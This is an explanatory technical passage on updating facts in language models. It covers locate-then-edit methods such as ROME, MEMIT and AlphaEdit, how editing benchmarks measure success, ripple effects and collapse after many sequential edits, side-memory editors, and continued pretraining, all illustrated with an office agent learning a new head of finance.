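1. Define C = KKᵀ, which records how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Because W has the smallest squared error, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ.
2. The condition on W′ adds an unknown column of numbers, Λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The best W′ satisfies W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.
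3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ.
4. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives **W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ**. This uses the fact that C is symmetric.
5. Putting this W′ into W′k∗ = v∗ gives Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The numerator of the last fraction is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the denominator is a single number. The change to W is therefore one column multiplied by one row, which is called a rank-one matrix. Nobody has the full list of stored keys, so the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

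By the same formula, the edit shifts the output for any other key k by Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, so it also affects subjects whose keys overlap with k∗. Suppose keys have only two numbers, C is the identity matrix, the finance key is (1, 0) and the key for the head of sales is (0.6, 0.8). The edit then shifts the sales output 60% as much as the finance output.

Meng and colleagues tested the editing method ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one for all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it ranked the true answer above the new one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this figure to 40.4%.

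ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing the answer to "The head of finance is" doesn't change the answer to "Ben's job is", which needs a second edit. The edited model also guesses when it lacks information. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. Let the columns of K₁ and V₁ be the new keys and values, and let C₀ be the estimated statistic for stored keys, scaled by how strongly the editor wants to protect them. The change to a layer is:

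Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT are different methods with the same goal. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the combined error on new and old facts, so a new fact may fit slightly less well.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another.

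MEMIT reduces the damage to stored facts but doesn't rule it out. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a step meant to prevent it. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and build a projection matrix, P, that removes every direction those keys use, so PK₀ = 0. They then add ΔP to the weights instead of Δ:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The outputs for the 100,000 keys stay the same, however large Δ is. To build P, AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are independent directions in the space of keys, and keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero because no protected key has a component along them. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so it keeps every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

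The protection also covers only the keys in the sample. In the two-number example, suppose K₀ contains only the sales key. The one direction it doesn't use is (0.8, −0.6), so the edit must use that direction alone. This table shows the shift in each output as a share of the shift in the finance output, leaving aside the terms that AlphaEdit adds to keep changes small:

| Subject and key | ROME | With the sales key protected |
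|---|---|---|
| Head of finance (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Head of sales (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% |
| Head of legal (0.6, −0.8) | 60% | 120% |

The edit no longer affects sales, but it affects legal twice as much as before, because nobody put the legal key in the sample.

Real results show a similar gap. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) used the method to make 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 99.3% of the edited prompts, but its score on prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. Both results are close to those Fang and colleagues reported. The method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families, and long sequences of edits cause further problems.

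Methods from 2026 still locate and change a few weights but alter other steps. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes two of them, UltraEdit and MOSE. UltraEdit doesn't use precomputed statistics on stored keys. MOSE multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to it, which better preserves the matrix's overall size and numerical stability. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* examines how to divide the intended change within a model's limited capacity. Other recent methods plan for related facts or train the model on the reason for a change.

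### What the standard measures count

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define four measures of an edit. In the table, f is the model before the edit, f′ is the model after it, and each measure is the share of prompts x that meet the condition:

| Measure | Prompts | Condition | In the office | Nearest AGM postulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
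| Efficacy (or reliability) | The edited prompt | f′(x) is the new answer | "The head of finance is" gives Ben. | Success |
| Generalization | Rephrasings of it | f′(x) is the new answer | "Who runs finance?" gives Ben. | Extensionality |
| Locality (or specificity) | Unrelated prompts | f′(x) = f(x) | The head of sales stays the same. | Inclusion |
| Portability | Prompts that depend on the edit | f′(x) is the answer that now follows | "Who approves invoice 17?" gives Ben. | Closure |

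These matches are loose. AGM's success postulate requires the agent to accept the new sentence, but an edit on CounterFact counts as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. Extensionality covers every logically equivalent sentence, while generalization tests mostly use simple rephrasings. ROME's one-way edits could pass those tests and still violate extensionality.

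Locality is the hardest to match. If an edit makes Ben head of sales as well, the agent gains a belief that doesn't follow from the news, which is what inclusion is meant to prevent. But inclusion only rules anything out when the news is consistent with the old beliefs, because otherwise K+φ contains every sentence. Most edits contradict an old belief, so locality is closer to preservation, the extra condition in AGM-Bench that protects beliefs unrelated to the news.

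None of the four measures covers AGM's consistency postulate, and Ren and colleagues note that many studies leave out portability. A method can therefore score well despite large failures. Yao, Chen and colleagues, who work on editing themselves, report that AlphaEdit scores 91.13% on rephrased prompts but that edited models still write unsatisfactory text in realistic use. A model edited to know a company's new chief executive may answer the direct question correctly, then give the old name when the question is part of a story or needs several steps.

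Most tests replace true facts with false ones, as CounterFact does. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found it easier to insert a falsehood into a model than to correct its mistakes, so scores on these tests may not show how well a method makes real corrections. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) instead uses several real-world changes at a time and tests whether they carry through to questions, code and mathematics that depend on them.

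### A test against exact Bayesian answers

When a real fact is edited, it is often unclear which of the model's other beliefs should change. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on a made-up world in which they could calculate every correct probability.

They took names and relations from Wikidata and generated a training text of 204 million tokens that covered 100,000 facts. The relations came in five pairs, and in each pair the first relation affects the second. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. Each fact appeared in ten sentences. At least six named the correct object, and the others could name a wrong one. The text also contained statements marked true or false and sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not". A model with 83 million weights was trained on the whole text about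 five times and learned more than 90% of the facts.

The standard of comparison was a Bayesian reasoner that learned from the same text by counting. It starts with a count of one for every possible object, adds one each time a sentence names that object, and divides by the total. To predict an occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

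Suppose, using invented counts, that there are only two schools and two occupations. Eight of the ten sentences about Arthur Green's education name the architecture school and two name the law school. The probability that he went to the architecture school is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the law school.

Suppose the sentences about other people give these counts:

| School | Architects | Lawyers | Probability of architect | Probability of lawyer |
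|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture school | 79 | 19 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Law school | 9 | 89 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 90/100 = 0.90 |

The probability that Green is an architect is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Now an edit states that he studied at the law school. The researchers gave each edit just enough weight to raise the new fact's probability to at least 0.95. Here that takes 168 extra counts, because (2 + 168 + 1)/(10 + 168 + 2) = 171/180 = 0.95. The probability that Green is an architect falls to 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.135, and the probability that he is a lawyer rises to 0.865. A model that accepts the edit should therefore also change its answer about his occupation.

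To edit the model, Hase and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They restricted the addition to rank one, so it had the same form as ROME's. They created 5,000 test cases, and about half of the edits contradicted the training text. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the Bayesian reasoner's, for all edits and for those that should have changed a dependent answer:

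| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Dependent answer should change: before | Dependent answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| A possible dependent fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A different relation for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

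The fall from 97% to 1% happened because the edit changed the correct answer and the model's answer almost never changed to match, not because the model forgot anything. In one example, the model learned a person's new university. The Bayesian reasoner changed her likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician in response, but the model did not. The model also didn't accept as true the statement that she had studied at the new university, even though it now completed the sentence about where she studied with that university's name.

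The edits did little harm when the dependent answers were already right. Where an edit fixed a fact that the model had failed to learn, accuracy on the edited fact rose from 0% to 100%, and accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 100% to 97%. These edits seem to change only the targeted answer, which keeps unrelated facts intact but leaves dependent facts out of date when they should change too.

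The model was tiny by current standards, and Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better. Its answers were also logically incoherent before any edit, so the editing method may not be the only cause. The Bayesian reasoner is also limited, because it adds the news to its old counts as if they all described the same unchanged world. That works for correcting an error, but not for Ben's appointment, because the old records about Ana were right for February.

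### Ripple effects

Edits to larger models do reach related facts, but not reliably the right ones. RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, tests facts near the edited one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used it to measure two rates for five methods on GPT-J. The first is the share of facts that should have changed and did. The second is the share of facts meant to stay the same that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards:

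| Method | Wanted changes made | Facts wrongly disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET, a related method | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts, despite its protection for stored keys. One likely reason is that ROME and its successors build the key from the subject alone. Other facts about the same subject, such as which floor the head of finance works on, use nearly the same key. Changing the value for that key can therefore change those facts too.

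*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this benchmark's usual procedure scores related facts only for edits that first pass a check. In the paper's tests of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 counted towards a score, depending on the condition. Two methods' scores may therefore come from different sets of edits, so comparing them needs some care.

Huang and colleagues propose JNO, which lists the neighbouring facts before making an edit and separates those that should change from those that should stay. It plans all the changes together and rejects the edit if the plan would fail to produce the intended answers. On RippleEdits, this improved both propagation and preservation by at least 7%. But JNO has to work out the consequences in advance using logical rules, so the edited model still doesn't do the reasoning itself.

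An edit can also affect facts with no obvious connection to it. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a change to a political fact that alters an answer about music. They predict such effects by comparing the model's internal states for two facts before any edit. The more similar the states, the more an edit to one fact tends to shift the output for the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and shift was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers chose test pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which probably makes the correlation higher than for random pairs. An editor could still use the method to decide which facts to check or protect.

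Editing a fact can also cause errors about distantly related facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that correct answers became wrong up to five steps away from an updated fact in a network of related facts. These errors extended further in larger models.

Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why small edits spread. A layer's output varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the output by an amount c in a direction whose typical size is t, the relative change is |c|/t, which is very large when t is close to zero. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction is about 40 million times as strong as the weakest, so a shift too small to notice in the strongest can overwhelm the normal signal in the weakest. This explains where a model is fragile, but it doesn't depend on the weak directions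 carrying anything important.

### Edits that clash with the model's reasoning

A model that writes at length has more chances to contradict an edit. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an edited model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then rejects that statement and says it is in Paris. They call the share of such answers the self-refutation rate. On direct questions, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% across the methods they tested on Llama-3.1-8B. They then asked questions that offered both the old and the new answer and invited the model to elaborate. Across both types of question, the rate was nearly 30% for AlphaEdit and as high as 47.3% for a fine-tuning method.

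Li and colleagues tested whether damage from editing caused this by starting an unedited model's answer with the new fact and letting it continue. Qwen-2.5-7B contradicted the new fact in 95.6% of cases. They conclude that overwriting isolated facts is flawed however well the method works. But an unedited model would be expected to reject a false statement about the Eiffel Tower, so this figure mostly shows how strongly the model's other beliefs support the old answer.

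The rate fell to 6.6% when the researchers supplied a story that explained the change, such as an agreement to dismantle the tower and move it to Rome. The story lets the model keep its old beliefs as facts about the past, which is how KM update treats a change in the world. Li and colleagues then developed CODE, which trains the model to reason without the story as it would if given the story. This lowered self-refutation to as little as 1.8% and raised accuracy on questions that need several steps to as much as 83.5%. For the office, the equivalent would be training the agent on the fact that Ben took over from Ana on 1 March, not just on Ben's name.

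When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an edit can fail without lowering its score on the standard test. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. The standard test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token, so the model never writes its reasoning. Editing methods scored up to 100% on this test. When the model reasoned freely and a judge checked whether both its reasoning and its answer used the edited fact, scores fell to as low as 0%.

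The study describes three kinds of failure:

- **Broken reasoning:** the edit destroys the format the model uses to separate its reasoning from its answer. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, a method that trains substitute weights, none of the outputs from the model Vision-R1 had a valid format.
- **Rejected edits:** the reasoning mentions the new fact and then overrules it. After an edit stating that a picture showed Brasenose College, Oxford, the model recognised the library of a Mexican university and said so.
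- **Shallow storage:** the model gives the new answer to the exact question it was edited on, but not to a rephrased question or a different photograph of the same thing.

The rejected edits are partly a result of the test, since the image did contradict the new fact and a sensible reasoner should trust the image. An office agent could face a similar conflict because of outdated evidence. After an edit changes the approver from Ana to Ben, the agent might recall dozens of invoices that Ana approved and conclude that she is still the approver.

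### Whether to edit at all

Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers should not edit facts in a model's weights. Hase and colleagues summarise their argument as being that language models are too unreliable, both in what they know and in how they respond to edits, to serve as editable stores of knowledge. Pinter and Elhadad suggested exploring alternatives, including keeping facts in documents that the model retrieves, though they recognised that the documents can conflict with the weights. Ren and colleagues' results support their position, since methods that edit weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities and a simple retrieval system did better than all of them in every condition tested.

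Hase and colleagues share many of these doubts about current methods, but they argue that research on editing is still necessary because developers need to be able to control individual beliefs in a model. Their examples are removing sensitive information, which a retrieved document cannot do, and adjusting beliefs that affect how safely a model behaves.

That reply is a good argument for developing better methods, but not for using the current ones to tell an office agent about Ben. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to train them. The company can instead put Ben's name in a staff directory that the agent reads, or train the agent on documents about the handover.

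## Making many edits one after another

The office agent needs only one edit when Ben takes over from Ana, but a general-purpose model would need thousands every month. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024, found more than 100,000 factual changes a month, and turned the changes into 506,035 questions. Some of these changes added facts that were already true, so the monthly figure overstates how many beliefs went out of date. When the researchers used ROME and MEMIT to apply the changes to Llama-2-7B one after another, accuracy collapsed within a few hundred edits.

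### How edits interfere

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, split each edit into two lists of numbers, α and β. When the layer receives a key k, the edit shifts its output by (βᵀk)α. The number βᵀk sets how strongly the edit acts, and α is what it adds. Ideally βᵀk would be zero for every key except the edit's own, but keys overlap. After T edits, the total shift at the key of edit e is:

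(β₁ᵀkₑ)α₁ + (β₂ᵀkₑ)α₂ + … + (β_Tᵀkₑ)α_T

Only one of these terms belongs to edit e, and the rest are errors. In the two-number example used for ROME, a later edit to the head of sales also shifts the finance output, by 60% as much as the sales output, so the earlier finance edit is no longer exact.

Small errors can add up. Suppose 100 other edits each shift the finance output by 5% of the size of a normal edit. The total error is five times the size of a normal edit if the shifts all point in the same direction, but only half that of a normal edit if they are at right angles to each other. An editing method can therefore reduce the overlap between keys, as AlphaEdit does, or keep the α lists at right angles. DeltaEdit adds the second remedy once the accumulated error at a new key passes a threshold.

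Cao and colleagues found that edit success fell sharply once the accumulated error passed a threshold. After 3,000 edits to GPT2-XL, the new answer was the most probable one for 25.7% of edited prompts with MEMIT, 85.9% with AlphaEdit and 93.8% with DeltaEdit. On Llama3-8B, the figure was zero for both ROME and MEMIT.

### Why whole models collapse

Repeated edits can also destroy abilities unrelated to the edited facts, a failure researchers call model collapse. Ren and colleagues found that ten ROME edits lowered a reasoning model's average accuracy by 2.7 points, but 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero.

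Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause in the structure of the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u, with strength σ. In LLaMA3-8B, the parts that make up the top 5% of the total strength alone recovered about 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tests. Random changes of a fixed size did the most harm when applied to the strongest directions.

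The researchers then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Edit success and general ability held up at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20. By then the strongest directions had turned almost 90 degrees from where they started.

This correlation alone does not show that the rotation causes the collapse, but the researchers also tested a remedy, REVIVE, which removes any part of an edit that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the norm of one weight matrix, a measure of its size, grew from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to only 163 with it. On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit collapsed completely after 8,000 edits, while models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports preserving general abilities through 3,000 edits by changing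 only a sparse set of components.

Ren and colleagues instead attribute the fragility to the weakest directions in a layer's output. In their data, larger relative shifts were associated with lower edit success for ROME and MEMIT, but not significantly for AlphaEdit. Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence because they disturbed chosen directions and measured the effect on test scores.

### Getting the result of one joint edit

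The damage depends partly on how an editor combines the edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that a single joint calculation can insert 10,000 facts and leave LLaMA3-8B working, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. They derive a rule for single edits that gives the same weights as the joint calculation. Without its weighting constants, the rule is:

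W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here v is the target output, and A is the sum of kkᵀ over the protected keys, every key edited so far, and the new key. The rule corrects only the gap between the target and the current output, and A limits changes in directions that earlier edits use.

Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on how much the weights can grow. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit is proportional to the number of edits, so it is 100 times as large after 10,000 edits as after 100. For methods that protect earlier keys, the limit grows logarithmically and is only about 1.8 times as large. Under the new rule, the limit stays constant. The proofs assume that keys and corrections stay bounded, which may not hold as a model nears collapse.

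After 10,000 single edits under this rule, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of edited prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. However, its locality score on CounterFact was 8.8%, so other answers changed even though the weights stayed stable. The exact match with joint editing also requires that edits to one layer do not alter the calculations for the next, but in MEMIT they do.

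When a fact changes twice, as when Carla later succeeds Ben, the two edits have nearly the same key but different targets, and the joint calculation produces a compromise between them. Under the second Darwiche-Pearl postulate, the later message would cancel the earlier one. To get that result, the maintainer has to remove Ben's edit from the calculation before adding Carla's.

### Judging documents after 1,000 edits

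A model can retain its edits and its exam score but become worse at deciding when to believe a document. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested this with 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test questions covered only unedited facts.

For a question q and a passage c, Anand compared two candidate answers, the one the unedited model remembers and an alternative:

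M(q, c) = log P(alternative | q, c) − log P(remembered | q, c)

Suppose the office agent's weights store Dana as head of legal and a passage names Erik. If the model gives Erik a probability of 0.6 and Dana 0.2, M is log 3, or about 1.1, so the model favours the passage. If the probabilities are swapped, M is about −1.1.

Each question came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, and the other three asserted the alternative as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or with unsupported authority. Anand separated these because a model that believes every passage would do well on true updates and badly on false claims.

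The average of M was a poor summary because rises for some facts cancelled falls for others. Anand instead measured how widely the values were spread and whether the model's most confident choices were still the most reliable. The second measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), roughly the average error rate as the model answers more questions, starting with those where it is most confident.

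Suppose a model gets three of four decisions right, and its error rate is computed over its one, two, three and four most confident decisions. If the mistake is its least confident decision, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average 6%. If the mistake is its most confident decision, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. Its accuracy over all four decisions is 75% in both cases.

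Anand used several controls to separate the effect of editing from general damage. Evaluating the model without any edits reproduced the baseline. Other controls added random noise of the same size as the edits, and stronger noise at five levels. Another trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. At 100 edits, this shuffled version narrowed the spread as much as an aggressive form of LoRA did, so Anand attributed the LoRA result to fine-tuning in general.

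The table shows the results after 1,000 edits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The spread is for plain false claims, as a share of its value before editing:

| Condition | Rise in AURC | Remaining spread | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0 | 100% | 0.6275 | 9.8 |
| Noise of matching size | 0.0054 | 98% | 0.6250 | 9.9 |
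| MEMIT | 0.1024 | 62% | 0.6050 | 11.5 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.1067 | 64% | 0.6275 | 29.0 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.1241 | 46% | 0.6100 | 39.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.1636 | 53% | 0.2750 | 30.7 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised AURC about twenty times as much as the matching noise. Error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Gentle LoRA typically shifted the model towards memory and MEMIT typically shifted it towards the passage, but both made the model worse at telling good passages from bad.

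The identical MMLU score is only limited evidence. All of Anand's scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a 400-question test, so differences of two or three points could be chance. Gentle LoRA also damaged the model, nearly tripling its perplexity. MEMIT is the clearer case because it raised AURC by 0.1024 with little change in perplexity, whereas noise strong enough to cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 raised AURC by only 0.0876.

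Anand next gave the models real retrieved documents. The collection held a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, plus 600 unrelated ones, and every model saw the same retrieved passages. Accuracy was 0.592 before editing, 0.454 after MEMIT and 0.471 after gentle LoRA. So if a company gives its agent a staff directory, editing the agent's weights could make the directory less useful. Ranking five edited models by their rise in AURC correctly predicted their order by retrieval accuracy, but for MEMIT the rise did not reliably predict which individual answers would fail.

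Three of the five pairings of model and method fell to about 0.25 on MMLU, which is chance. These were AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and aggressive LoRA on Mistral-7B. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. The score also depended on the order of the edits, with AlphaEdit scoring 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175 on Qwen for the same 1,000 edits in three different orders. It scored 0.2275 with batches of 50 and 0.5750 with batches of 200, which fits Liu and colleagues' case for joint editing. Anand used published settings but estimated the statistics on stored keys from a smaller sample, which may have weakened MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

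Only 174 of 500 test questions passed the main filter on Qwen, and only 66 remained in a check on a second dataset. Qwen and Mistral each have about 7 billion weights. On Mistral, gentle LoRA raised AURC by 0.0467, 0.0897 or 0.1493 depending on the order of the edits, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The retrieval test was unusually hard because every question came with conflicting documents.

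### Keeping edits outside the main weights

Side-memory editors avoid most of this damage by leaving the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores a key and a replacement value for each edit, and uses the value when the model's internal state is close enough to the key. WISE trains a copy of one layer on the edits, and a router sends each query to either the copy or the original.

Both methods protect unrelated answers, but they have trouble recognising when an edit applies. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares them with its own side memory after 15,000 edits to LLaMA-3:

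| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE keeps almost every edit but often misses rephrased questions, while WISE gradually loses edits. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) improves the matching by comparing only the directions of internal states, not their sizes, and by moving each query slightly towards the stored keys before looking for a match. In a test with 1,000 edits, comparing directions raised the score on rephrasings from 0.07 to 0.33, and also moving the queries raised it to 0.93. All three of HoReN's scores stayed above 0.89 after 50,000 edits, although it did worse on questions with less regular wording.

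Another approach stores a small LoRA adapter for each edit. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compresses each adapter and checks that it still works before storing it, which cuts memory use by a factor of 5.2. The paper's main tests supply the right adapter for each question, so they give little evidence about whether a router would find it.

Better matching does not make the model reason from an edit. "Who runs finance?" may activate the entry for Ben, but "Who approves invoice 17?" resembles no stored key and goes to the original weights, where Ana is still the likelier answer. HoReN treats edits as independent and does not handle reasoning across several of them. If Carla succeeds Ben, it adds an entry for her without removing his, so a later question could still match Ben's.

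### Checks after each batch

Because damage can rise suddenly, a maintainer should test the model after every batch of edits and keep a copy of the last version that passed. The tests should let the model write its answers freely and use questions that were not used to make the edits.

| What to check | When to roll back |
|---|---|
| The new edits and a random sample of older ones, with rephrasings | Older edits start to fail, or the model returns to a superseded answer. |
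| Facts that should follow from the edits, and facts that should stay the same | Invoices still go to Ana, or the edit changes the head of sales. |
| General knowledge, reasoning and perplexity | Any of them worsens by more than normal variation. |
| True, outdated and misleading documents about unedited facts | Accuracy falls, or errors rise among the most confident answers. |
| The size and strongest directions of the edited weights | Either changes abruptly; stop and run the full tests before release. |

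The maintainer can estimate normal variation by repeating the tests on the unedited model and on copies with a little random noise added. On a 400-question exam, a fall from 0.63 to 0.60 could easily be chance, but a fall to 0.55 is much less likely to be. The maintainer should also compare each version with the original model, because comparing it only with the previous version could miss a series of small losses.

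Edits stored in a side memory can be rolled back more selectively. *REPAIR* (2025) removes an edit when its error rate on new examples passes a set threshold. When edits change the main weights, later changes build on earlier ones, so deleting one edit from the middle of the sequence is unsafe. The maintainer should instead restore the original weights, drop failed and superseded edits from the list, and apply the rest together.

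## Training on new documents

An edit starts from a short statement of one fact. Documents can include much more, such as when a change happened, why, and what follows from it. A developer can train a new model from scratch on up-to-date text, continue pretraining the existing model on recent text, or finetune it on documents written to convey one change.

### Training again from scratch

A new model has no outdated weights to correct, but training one from scratch takes the most computation. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining with updating, using 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. Training a model with 3 billion weights from scratch seven times, roughly every two years, took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, while updating one model every month took 440 billion.

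The developer also has to repeat the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and loses any edits made to the old weights. The new model can still learn old facts if the new training text includes them.

Retraining is too expensive for developers to do often, so the model becomes outdated between runs. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that web text drifts over time, and that models trained on older text lose more performance on newer text than models trained on newer text lose on older text.

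### Continuing on recent text

Continued pretraining starts from the existing weights, so a developer can do it every month. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. Li and colleagues tested several remedies, two of which matter most.

The first is a gentler schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the basic schedule, the rate rises at the start of each month's training and then falls along a cosine curve. The gentler schedule also lowers the peak each month.

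The second is replay, which mixes old documents into the new training text. Suppose each month's training uses B tokens, with a share α from the newest crawl and the rest split evenly among the earlier crawls. In month t, each earlier crawl then supplies (1 − α)B/(t − 1) tokens. With α = 1/2, the newest crawl in month 114 supplies half the text and each earlier crawl about 0.44%. With α = 1/t, every crawl supplies about 0.88%.

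The table compares each method with a model retrained on data from all 114 months. The figures are differences in log perplexity on held-out web pages, so lower is better. A figure of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher than the retrained model's.

| Method | Older months | Newest month |
|---|---|---|
| Basic schedule, no replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Falling peak, no replay | 0.058 | −0.002 |
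| Basic schedule, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Falling peak, half replay | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Basic schedule, equal share from every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the model did best on the newest month but forgot the older ones. Giving each month an equal share of the training data prevented the forgetting but left too little new text. Using replay for half of the data, with a falling peak learning rate, almost matched retraining on older months and beat it on the newest, partly because the latest retrained model could be nearly two years old. Retraining kept a small lead on 22 standard tasks, with an average score of 50.6 against 49.3.

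The right amount of replay depends on the subject, because replay protects old knowledge whether or not it is still true. Replay helped with questions about mathematics, where old answers stay correct, but hurt with PyTorch, a programming library that has changed quickly since it first appeared in 2016. On the documentation for current versions, the score worsened from −0.002 without replay to 0.032 with half replay and 0.119 with equal shares.

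In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, then asked them questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.043 on events after the cutoff and 0.027 on earlier events. Each model's average score on thirteen general tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original.

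These averages hide a lot of forgetting. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most, corrected 26.0% of its answers to true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff and spoiled 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons, the researchers fitted this line:

share of answers spoiled = 0.60 × share corrected + 0.025

A run that corrects 20% of the answers would therefore spoil about 14.5%. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since a model that is guessing on a true-or-false question can switch from right to wrong. But no setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

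The training took fairly little compute and ran on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as training on 40 billion tokens of lower quality, and most of the benefit came in the first third of training. LoRA matched full training if its added matrices were large enough. It saved memory but not time, and it left the original weights intact for a rollback.

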